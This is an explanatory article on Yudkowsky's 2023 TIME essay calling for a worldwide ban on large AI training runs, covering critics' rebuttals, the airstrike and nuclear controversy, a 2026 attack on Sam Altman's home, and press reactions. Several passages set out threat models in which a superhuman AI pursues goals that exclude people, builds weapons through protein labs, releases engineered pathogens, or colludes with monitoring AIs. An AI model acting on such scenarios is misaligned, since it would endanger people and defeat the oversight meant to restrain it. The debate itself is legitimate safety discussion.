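# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay "Shut It All Down" and the controversy over it

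## What the essay argued and what it asked for

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence, published in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky argues that a superhuman AI, meaning one much more capable than people at thinking and planning, would kill everyone on Earth if anyone built it with the methods of the time. He asks governments to ban the computations that could produce one, worldwide and indefinitely. Most of the controversy since has concerned one sentence near the end, about enforcing the ban by airstrike. Readers' views of that sentence depend largely on how much of the earlier argument they accept.

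Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend and care about what people care about. He has worked on the problem since 2001, and by 2023 he had more or less given up hope. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Not everyone thought his warnings had helped his cause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AI (Bhaimiya, *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*), a remark that a Bloomberg writer took as a jab.

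OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023, and the model did strikingly well on standardised exams. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most eminent researchers, also signed, as Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained two days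 after the letter that the request covered neither AI research in general nor systems already on the market.

The signatories wanted to halt large training runs. A language model consists of billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure. A training run is the months-long computation that adjusts those numbers, over trillions of words of text, until the model performs well. Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but as Kraus puts it, nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviour they encode. Training takes place on a GPU cluster, a large group of specialised chips in a datacenter.

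Yudkowsky called the pause "an improvement on the margin" and expressed respect for everyone who had signed the letter. He did not sign it because he thought it understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". The letter referred to "human-competitive" intelligence, but he thought the danger lay in AI smarter than humans, past thresholds that nobody can calculate in advance and that a lab might cross without noticing.

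### The argument for extinction

Yudkowsky writes in the TIME essay that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He considers this the obvious outcome rather than a remote possibility.

The claim is conditional on someone building superintelligent AI, so one way to avoid its conclusion is to deny that anyone can. The writer Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to make such machines or whether they are possible, and that simply enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. The record since 2023 offers little support for this view. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, observes that each GPT generation has outdone the one before, and that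 an internal OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability. Arguments from trend can fail, but this trend has already outlasted several predictions of its end.

If someone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI, Yudkowsky expects that it will not do what people want and will not care about them or about sentient life in general. He thinks developers could in principle instil that kind of caring, but that nobody currently knows how. He does not expect malice, and quotes the line that the AI neither loves you nor hates you, "and you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

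The essay offers little support for this claim. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give their reasons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Kraus reviews. They argue that training that rewards success produces a system that behaves as though it wants things, in the mundane sense that a chess program wants to win and so protects its queen. What the system comes to want need not match what its trainers selected for. Evolution favoured creatures that survive and reproduce, but it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful could acquire a strange goal that produces helpful behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards.

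Kraus objects that AI developers have control over training that no one had over evolution. They can pause to check progress, devise test cases and make changes. They also have to ship a useful product and comply with European law, pressures that had no equivalent in evolution. This objection seriously weakens the analogy, but it weakens the underlying worry less, because engineers who test a model observe its behaviour in the test and still cannot interpret the numbers that produce it. Research on interpreting them has made progress, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers could see a problem and still be unable to fix it.

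Other critics ask why a capable system would want to push people aside. The page for a podcast interview with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, opens with the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. The usual answer is that it need not, but that a system without that desire could still seek resources and freedom from interference because they help with nearly any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise in the field, disputes it at length in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, and finds the concept too murky to have made real predictions and, on its best reading, a poor guide to how AI systems behave.

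Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the machine that consumes human bodies as raw material. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on that image. In the book's own story, the AI's power plants and solar panels cover the Earth, leaving no room for what people need. The argument requires only a system whose goals leave people out, and nobody can yet examine the numbers inside a given system and tell whether it has such goals.

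An AI's indifference would be fatal only if people could not defend themselves, and Yudkowsky argues that they could not. He compares the contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He asks readers to imagine an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than humans (thousands in the 2025 book, according to Kraus's summary). It starts out confined to computers, but he thinks an AI with only an internet connection could build artificial life by using laboratories that already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences.

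Pinker's best argument on this point, in a passage that Alexander quotes, is that the pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals through dull and clever people up to omniscience. Any real intelligent system, he says, is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment. A mind a million times faster than ours would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. The commentator Mike Brock makes a related complaint about comparisons with animals in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), and it applies to Yudkowsky's image of Australopithecus fighting *Homo sapiens*. Such a comparison makes the listener picture helplessness without identifying what the machine can do or how that would give it power over people who resist.

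Alexander replies that he needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. Abilities also rise together across models, so those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often with no special training in either. He adds that Pinker's view has already led to a wrong prediction. In 2022 the two argued over whether larger models would overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Pinker guessed they would not, but GPT-4 solved that problem easily.

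That is a fair answer to the claim that there is no general ability to extrapolate, but it doesn't address the point about experiments. On that point, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data, rely on simulation, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could speed up the work enormously, but he doubts that it makes microscopic self-replicating factories easy to build, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people. He also lists obstacles that people could put in its way: tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories, cheap models that read everything a suspect system writes, and billions of other AI agents with reasons to stop any single one from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude with one another instead, since nobody would know how to keep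 them on our side. This reply works only if alignment is as hard as they believe, because aligning the watching AIs even roughly would change the odds of a takeover.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the subject in November, starting from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI quietly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens and then activates the pathogens. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the quarrel, credits Pinker with the argument that machines are in no position to exterminate the people who supply their chips and electricity. By the same account, Alexander answers that people will hand over the controls voluntarily. The disagreement is therefore about how long people would choose to keep the machines dependent on them.

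Yudkowsky next argues that engineers can normally learn from early failures, such as lost rockets, but not with superhuman AI. If the first try goes wrong, he writes, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". He adds that the field would be shut down immediately if it were held to the standards of rigour for an ordinary road bridge.

Kraus objects that the first superhuman system will have predecessors, and that developers can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so relying on the earlier tests is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it survived on Earth. Kraus asks why they expect such a sharp difference between the two. They may be thinking of how human intelligence far surpassed that of chimpanzees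 once brains had grown a few times larger, but he finds a jump of that kind far from certain in machines.

Yudkowsky's argument here is stronger than the exchange suggests. Even if progress is perfectly smooth, there must be a first system whose failure would be irreversible. Smooth progress would mean that people had been able to practise on a very similar system just below that threshold. Whether that is enough practice depends on how much changes between the two systems and whether anyone is paying attention. Kraus thinks the book's story is too pessimistic about attention, since its developers do no real safety testing and nobody in it suspects an AI when a plague breaks out.

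Yudkowsky argues that adequate preparation could take far longer than the six months proposed in the pause letter. He observes that more than 60 years passed between the first work on artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and says that making a superhuman one safe, in the minimal sense of "not killing literally everyone", could well take half as long. The figure of 30 years is a rough comparison, not a derived estimate, but his case against the letter would hold even if the figure were five years.

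AI itself could shorten the wait, and Kraus considers this perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky's essay treats it as a reason for alarm. He writes that OpenAI's declared intention to have a future AI "do our AI alignment homework" ought to make any sensible person panic, and that DeepMind "has no plan at all". Both remarks describe early 2023. OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, and Google DeepMind published a long technical account of its approach to safety in April 2025. The underlying objection still applies. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI able to solve alignment unaided would already be too intelligent to trust, and that people cannot tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Kraus thinks it hard to rule out a middle range, in which systems are capable enough to have useful ideas but safe enough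 not to kill anyone. The claim about checking deserves the most scrutiny, because if people can reliably check proposed solutions, an untrustworthy assistant can still be useful, and if they cannot, a longer pause does not obviously help them either.

According to Yudkowsky, many researchers at the AI companies believe they are heading for catastrophe, and say so more readily in private than in public. They keep going because each believes that others would carry on if he or she quit. He calls this a collective action problem and wants the rest of humanity to step in. The pause letter took much the same view, describing labs "locked in an out-of-control race" in a passage that Mila quotes. Such fears have since become more public. Newport describes several employees of the AI company Anthropic announcing online in September 2026 that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of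 people within a few years. As far as Newport's account goes, they went on building it, which is roughly what one would expect if Yudkowsky is right.

Someone who accepts the diagnosis may still doubt the remedy, because governments can slow a race with measures well short of prohibition. Kraus expects visible disruptions on the way to superintelligence, such as job losses, deepfake scams and perhaps bioterrorism. He thinks public alarm could lead to helpful regulation, particularly if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus says would need its own book to assess.

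Extinction follows only if the AI does not care about people, defeats them, and allows them no second attempt. Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. If the three steps are independent, each would have to be about 99.8 per cent likely to produce that figure, and on the evidence above none is close. If each were 80 per cent likely, the combined chance would be 51 per cent. Alexander, who takes the danger seriously and quarrelled with Pinker about it for months, puts the chance between one in five and one in three. Robbins reports that Pinker dismisses all such figures as "moods with decimal points". The weakness of the premises undermines Yudkowsky's certainty more than it undermines the case for drastic action, because a government does not need to be 99.5 per cent certain before it acts. Kraus finds the case unproven but adds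 that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

As an aside, Yudkowsky gives a separate reason to stop, which is that nobody knows how to tell whether AI systems are conscious. The danger he describes doesn't depend on whether they are. He thought GPT-4 was probably only imitating talk of self-awareness. But he wrote that if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, people could no longer justifiably say that it was probably not self-aware. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

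### The terms of the ban

Before he turns to policy, Yudkowsky quotes a private email about a child's lost tooth. The email is a rhetorical device that helps readers picture everyone's death through one particular child, and his argument does not depend on it.

The prohibition Yudkowsky proposes in the TIME essay is indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He names no condition for lifting it. If it begins in the United States, he argues, China must be able to see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage, since the technology "can have no true owner" and would kill the people of both countries.

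If he had a free hand, Yudkowsky might make one exemption, for AI systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that they learn nothing from internet text and never reach the point of talking or planning. These conditions follow from his argument, because a system that cannot plan could not outmanoeuvre anybody. But he would drop the exemption immediately if it complicated the negotiations.

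The essay's other proposals concern hardware. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient.

A fixed cap on computing would become too loose as algorithms improved. Suppose a dangerous level of capability takes 100 units of computing, and the treaty caps every training run at 50. If researchers then find an algorithm that is twice as efficient, the dangerous level takes only 50 units, and a legal run can reach it. The cap would have to fall to 25 to restore the old margin. In general, if capability depends on computing multiplied by efficiency, *C* × *E*, then keeping it below a limit *K* means keeping *C* below *K*/*E*. If efficiency doubled every year, a cap that began at 50 would have to fall to about 1.6 after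 five years.

The ban would therefore become stricter over time, reaching machines that nobody considered large when it began. Its administrators would have to know how efficient the best algorithms were, including any that their inventors kept secret. In 2023 Yudkowsky did not propose outlawing the search for better algorithms, but by 2025 he and Soares did. As Kraus describes it, the treaty in their book would shut down any AI research that could result in superintelligence, and so would directly restrict the growth of *E*.

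The remaining terms are meant to stop the computing from moving elsewhere. Governments would track every GPU sold, because a buyer could otherwise assemble a large cluster from many small purchases. They would also make immediate multinational agreements to prevent companies from moving prohibited training runs to other countries. If a country stayed outside those agreements and built a cluster anyway, Yudkowsky was willing to go as far as destroying it by airstrike.

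## What the airstrike passage says and whether it calls for violence

In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky tells his readers that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, they should "be less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The sentence has no stated subject. It is the last in a series of commands that only governments could carry out, such as "Track all GPUs sold", and in the next paragraph Yudkowsky says that "allied nuclear countries" should accept the risk. So the states that have joined the ban would order the strike, against a data center in a country that has not joined. Large GPU clusters in member countries are not targets, because their own governments would already have shut them down.

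Some of the wording is loose. Building the cluster is enough to justify a strike, so the allies need not show that anyone has begun a training run. Yudkowsky doesn't say how big the cluster must be, although he mentions large ones earlier in the paragraph, and he doesn't mention a warning. Two days later he described the target more narrowly, as a datacenter "that might kill everyone on Earth", and in 2026 he wrote of striking only if diplomacy failed. The narrower description may matter little to Yudkowsky, who thinks any sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, but it would matter a great deal to a government that put the chance at one in a thousand.

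Yudkowsky asks governments to "be willing" to bomb a rogue datacenter, and to let other countries see that they are, in the hope that the threat alone keeps anyone from building one. The clause could still lead to violence, because a government that is really willing to strike will do so if the threat fails.

### "Bomb datacenters"

Journalists soon shortened the passage. Futurism quoted the clause accurately and included its condition. But its writer also summed up the essay's remedy as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase Yudkowsky did not use. The article's web address also contains the words "bomb datacenters".

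Mike Solana, in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, a piece for the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, also quoted the clause word for word, then mocked "rogue datacenter" by repeating it in capitals. His list of the essay's demands is less faithful. He writes that Yudkowsky wants to "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", which changes the target from a building to a country and drops the condition that the country be outside the agreement. The trade press was more faithful. Data Center Dynamics put Yudkowsky's own clause in its headline, and AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opens with the idea that "we may have to bomb rogue data centres", which keeps the word "rogue".

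Yudkowsky has complained about the short version ever since. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says that some of his opponents have fabricated a quotation in which he calls for "bombing datacenters". When he objects, they tell him that it amounts to the same thing. He answers that if the difference is worth lying about, it must be important.

He is right about the quotation. Putting those two words in quotation marks under his name misquotes him, though neither Futurism nor Solana did that. As a paraphrase, the phrase is accurate about the means, because an airstrike on a building is a bombing. But it omits "rogue", and therefore the context of a treaty already in force. A reader who saw only the short version could reasonably think that Yudkowsky wanted someone to attack Microsoft's or Google's datacenters in 2023, when his plan for those was to have governments shut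 them down.

### Nuclear strikes

Vice made a more serious charge in an article headlined *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. According to the article, Yudkowsky wanted the world to bomb GPU clusters and to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology".

Vice based this on a long quotation from the paragraph after the airstrike clause. Yudkowsky writes there that diplomats should openly rank preventing extinction by AI "above preventing a full nuclear exchange". They should also say that the allies with nuclear weapons would accept some risk of nuclear war to make large training runs less likely.

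The headline is a fair, if lurid, rendering of the first of these. Yudkowsky considers extinction worse than nuclear war, and he thinks developing superhuman AI under present conditions would lead to extinction. The essay does not support the claim about threatening to nuke countries, because a country can accept a risk of nuclear war without proposing to start one. Vice also imagined the United States and China bombing each other's datacenters. Yudkowsky wanted both countries in the agreement, though the scenario would fit his proposal if China refused to join.

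Yudkowsky replied on 31 March 2023, in the second of two addenda that he first posted on Twitter. He wrote that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant that the allies should destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return. He would accept the risk of a nuclear exchange "initiated by the other country". He thought the taboo against first use still made sense, and he saw no reason to discard it to add GPU farms to the list of forbidden things. He wanted the threat spelled out because, in his view, both world wars began when countries were unclear about what would make them fight. He said that, for the same reason, he would have stated it openly if he had meant nuclear first use.

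This refutes the claim that the essay proposes nuclear strikes. But when Yudkowsky quotes his own sentence in the addendum as "Make it explicit... that allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk", he omits the clause that ranks preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice based its headline on that clause, and Yudkowsky never explains how it fits with the taboo.

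The ranking and the nuclear taboo can conflict. Suppose a country outside the agreement builds its cluster under a mountain, where conventional bombs can't reach it. If the cluster would cause extinction, and extinction is worse than nuclear war, the ranking favours using a nuclear weapon. Observing the taboo would mean letting the training run go ahead. In 2026 Yudkowsky wrote that "a conventional missile will do quite well", but that doesn't address clusters that conventional weapons can't destroy.

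Yudkowsky also doesn't say how much risk he means by "some risk." Suppose a strike lowers the chance of extinction by *p* and raises the chance of nuclear war by *q*. If extinction is worse than nuclear war, the strike is worth making whenever *q* is no larger than *p*. Someone who believes the datacenter would almost certainly kill everyone could therefore accept a very large *q*.

The nuclear reading of the TIME essay is wrong, but it comes partly from an earlier interview. In it, Yudkowsky wondered aloud how the world might get to the point where the United States and China signed a treaty to enforce a ban with nuclear weapons. He later said that he had forgotten the remark, that he had been trying to picture an end state rather than propose a policy, and that he recanted and apologised for it. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls "nuking datacenters" another fabricated quotation and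 doesn't mention the interview.

### Lawful force and the charge of incitement

Yudkowsky's first addendum, dated 30 March 2023, answers people who had described his proposal as simply a call for violence. He begins by crediting George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit that "politics rests on force". Orwell thought that describing mass graves in vague euphemisms was a totalitarian tactic, which let brutal policies win support without anyone having to justify the harm they did. Heinlein thought it undignified for unarmed citizens to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carry guns on their behalf.

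Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who asks for a law should be frank about the violence that enforcing it may lead to. People who defy the law go to jail, and if they try to escape, somebody may shoot them. An effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He invites critics to argue that his treaty does not justify such harm, and says he described the harm so that they could make that argument.

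Yudkowsky rejects the claim that calling for a treaty is the same as calling for violence. He says that when people reject violence, they ordinarily mean unlawful force, and are not objecting to punching a mugger or collecting taxes. He grants that the line between lawful and unlawful force does not always separate right from wrong, and that one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery, but he thinks the line still matters. For example, he thinks laws restricting new housing are wrong, but that nobody should shoot the city councillor who enforces them. He warns that people who blur the distinction "may even encourage actual terrorism".

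An airstrike kills whoever is in the building, no matter who ordered it, and Yudkowsky concedes much of this objection. He says that threatening such things without having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. If "violence" means physical harm to people, the passage does call for violence under a stated condition.

The strike's legality is a bigger problem. A country that never joined the ban has broken no promise by building a datacenter, so it is hard to see what law the strike would enforce. Yudkowsky admits in the second addendum that most treaties bind only their signatories. He calls an attack on a non-signatory "extraordinary" and cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

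In 2026 Yudkowsky offered an account of lawful force that relies less on treaties. He writes that in a well-run state, force is predictable and avoidable, and comes from a short list of sources whose rules even a fairly dim person can learn. If the allies announced a strike in advance and a government ignored their warnings, the strike would be predictable and avoidable for that government, but much less avoidable for an electrician working the night shift at the data centre. Yudkowsky limits his account to high-functioning states, recognising that states also use force capriciously. So the policy he describes could be lawful in his sense, but a government's authorisation would not be enough. The allies would also have to announce their rules and keep to them.

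Incitement is a different charge from violence because it concerns what a reader might do. Private citizens can't carry out an airstrike, and Yudkowsky doesn't ask them to do anything violent. Solana worried that the essay's premise could still lead someone to violence. He compared people who fear AI with people who call abortion murder, and asked why, if a factory down the block were killing newborn babies, the believers weren't planting pipe bombs. He did not expect Yudkowsky to arm himself, but he thought someone less stable might, and he ended with the words "You're going to get someone killed."

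### The attack of April 2026

Three years later, some people thought this had nearly happened. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old Texan travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company and threw a Molotov cocktail at the man's home on 10 April 2026. The home was Sam Altman's, and the fire burned an exterior gate but injured nobody. The suspect then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

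Police reported finding a jug of kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. The suspect also wrote of "our impending extinction", according to court papers quoted by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026).

The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. California has charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty on 5 May, as Newsday (2026) reported. His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. As of the latest report, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (8 July 2026), a judge had set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet tested the allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

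Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, named Yudkowsky, telling Fortune (2026) that when people like him keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone is driven to extremes.

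Others pointed out that the heads of AI companies had issued similar warnings. Even people inside OpenAI seemed to differ, according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". His colleague Jason Wolfe objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, but softened his objection after reading Lehane's remarks in full.

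There is evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the suspect, but none of these accounts ties the suspect to the TIME essay. In January 2026 the suspect gave an interview under a pseudonym to the podcast *The Last Invention*. As quoted in The Independent's *Sam Altman suspect called for 'Luigi'ing some tech CEOs' months before attack* (2026), he named Yudkowsky as an influence and said he had come to realise that "very few of his main criticisms ever got refuted". The article quotes a line from the TIME essay between those two remarks, but the reporter added it. The Justice Department's summary of the seized document mentions neither the essay nor Yudkowsky.

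The suspect's reported remarks about violence also bear little resemblance to the airstrike passage. He wrote to the podcast's producers about "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. In the interview, he called violence impractical and said that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means" before considering it, which leaves it open as a last resort. He had posted on a forum run by the campaign group PauseAI, which says he was never a formal member. He also asked on the forum of another group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after someone told him it would.

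None of this refutes Weiss-Blatt, whose complaint is about the belief in extinction rather than one passage. If the document is his, that belief was plainly on his mind. But many people hold the same belief and have never hurt anyone, and a single case cannot show how much of the act came from the idea and how much from the illness his lawyer describes. Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit Kairos encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme action, and said that preventing this needed continuing work.

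### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

Yudkowsky defends the 2023 wording in part of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after the attack. He says TIME gave him one day to write the essay because it would otherwise not have been topical, but he thought he had phrased the airstrike passage quite carefully. He had supposed that, even out of context, readers would see that he meant states protecting a ban that already worked, not "some guy with a truck bomb" attacking one datacenter while all the others kept running.

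Most of the essay argues that the man with the truck bomb would achieve nothing. A ban on superhuman AI has to hold everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people in California. Private violence can only remove one person or one company. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, rivals would buy the chips that company had planned to buy, and its researchers would find other jobs.

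Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success helps. Activists who stop one coal-fired power station leave the world slightly cooler than it would have been. He says stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only a little later.

This is his reply to the pipe-bomb argument, although he does not mention Solana. He says people expect anyone desperate enough to turn to violence because they assume that a sufficiently terrible act must be useful. He asks how sure a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies, and answers that it makes no difference, since killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He adds that people in 1945 who feared the spread of nuclear weapons would end in a war that burned their families did not attack the owners of uranium mines, and that some of them worked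 for years on the agreements that slowed the spread.

He adds that violence damages the cause because it frightens the public, and he thinks the public is right to be frightened. He reproduces posts in which supporters of faster AI development taunt their opponents for not resorting to violence, and tells young readers to draw the obvious conclusion that violence would help those supporters. He hopes Altman will have no reason to fear "fire in the night" or anything else except the law.

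The argument's weakness is that nearly all of it rests on the claim that violence would not work. Yudkowsky says he will not belabour the point that people on his side may have morals, because some readers would find it unconvincing. Yet he grants that less research would mean "slightly more time", which someone who thinks the end is near may badly want. To dissuade that person, he needs to show that violence would set back a treaty by more than it would delay the research. He says that statistics favour nonviolent movements, but gives no figures. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford who studies political movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that the opposition to AI was gaining leverage even as people condemned its fringe. McAdam may be wrong about this case, but the question is open enough that Yudkowsky's argument would have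 been stronger if he had said plainly that firebombing a man's house is wrong whether or not it works.

Weiss-Blatt is talking about what frightened people do, so the argument that violence is futile does not answer her either. A man in acute psychosis, if that is what he was, is unlikely to be persuaded by a sound argument that executives are replaceable. Yudkowsky responds that the leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, that they do ask, and that given the rate of mental illness they cannot succeed every time. He argues that society should not let "the whim of any madman" decide what people may say about a danger to everyone.

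That is a good defence of talking about extinction in public, but a weaker defence of telling people it is almost certain, as Yudkowsky did when he put the chance at 99.5 per cent. A one in five chance would justify much the same treaty and give a desperate reader more reason to wait. If Yudkowsky believes the higher figure, he is entitled to state it. But in 2023 he asked people who call for laws to be honest about the force those laws require, and he should be just as honest about the effect of near-certainty on an unstable reader.

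## The White House question and the first public reaction

Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy quoted the essay's main prediction at a White House press briefing on Thursday 30 March 2023, within a day of the essay's publication.

### The exchange in the briefing room

Doocy started with the pause letter, according to the White House transcript. He told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it, and he asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre had nothing to announce, but said the administration had already addressed a number of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and that "a comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a cohesive approach. The Blueprint, which the White House published in October 2022, is a non-binding set of five principles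 for automated systems. They cover safety, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative, but do not limit how powerful a system anyone may train.

Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was predicting that, without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She replied that she could say only that a comprehensive process was in place. She added that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns.

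Doocy asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. Jean-Pierre said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously and that she did not want to get ahead of its findings. She added that Doocy had described the risks "in a very dramatic way". He asked if anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. She agreed that it was "pretty dramatic" and thanked him for the drama. By then she had used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times. The next reporter returned to the subject of an American journalist whom Russia had just detained, and called it "a little more serious topic".

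Press Secretary Jean-Pierre never said whether the prediction was crazy. When Doocy pressed her on it, she talked about the pause letter, which does not contain that prediction. Doocy had named neither Yudkowsky nor TIME, which made the source harder to recognise. He also didn't mention the airstrikes, so nobody asked Jean-Pierre whether the United States would bomb another country's datacenter.

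Doocy also changed the prediction. In his version everyone dies if there is no indefinite pause, whereas Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if somebody built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, and proposed the pause to prevent that. Someone who remembers Doocy's version could reasonably treat each further year of AI development as evidence against it, but Yudkowsky's prediction isn't tested until somebody builds such an AI. The question about self-awareness added to the confusion, because Yudkowsky does not think the danger depends on whether an AI is self-aware.

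Fox News corrected most of this in its report, which names Yudkowsky and quotes his sentence with its condition. When its reporters followed up, Jean-Pierre referred them to the National Security Council, which had still not commented more than 24 hours later. Fox described the White House as largely on the sidelines while lawmakers in both parties were starting to call for oversight of AI.

Other reports were less careful. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy about a "robot apocalypse" and wrongly said the briefing took place on Friday. Asher's (2023) report for The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, also got the day wrong. It put Doocy's words about an indefinite pause inside the quotation from Yudkowsky, as if he had written them, and presented Jean-Pierre as referring to a letter from Yudkowsky's institute when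 she meant the pause letter.

None of the three reports mentions airstrikes. People who learned of the essay from the briefing therefore heard Yudkowsky's prediction but almost nothing about the policy he proposed. Those who saw Vice's headline about nuclear war learned of the most alarming part of that policy.

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies, and in October Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs but did not ban them. Neither the transcript nor the coverage contains evidence that Doocy's question contributed to these actions, and the timing alone doesn't show that it did, because Jean-Pierre had described a process that was already running.

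### Whether the essay helped its cause

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who already feared AI. Many of them write on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One member there expected the proposal to fail and thought the failure would damage the whole field's credibility, making it harder to work with people who took alignment seriously but also wanted the benefits of AI. Another thought that everyone else who worried about AI would be labelled a Luddite, especially if decades went by without an apocalypse. A third, who was more sympathetic, worried that if governments took fright and then nothing terrible happened for a few years, they would be harder to alarm the next time.

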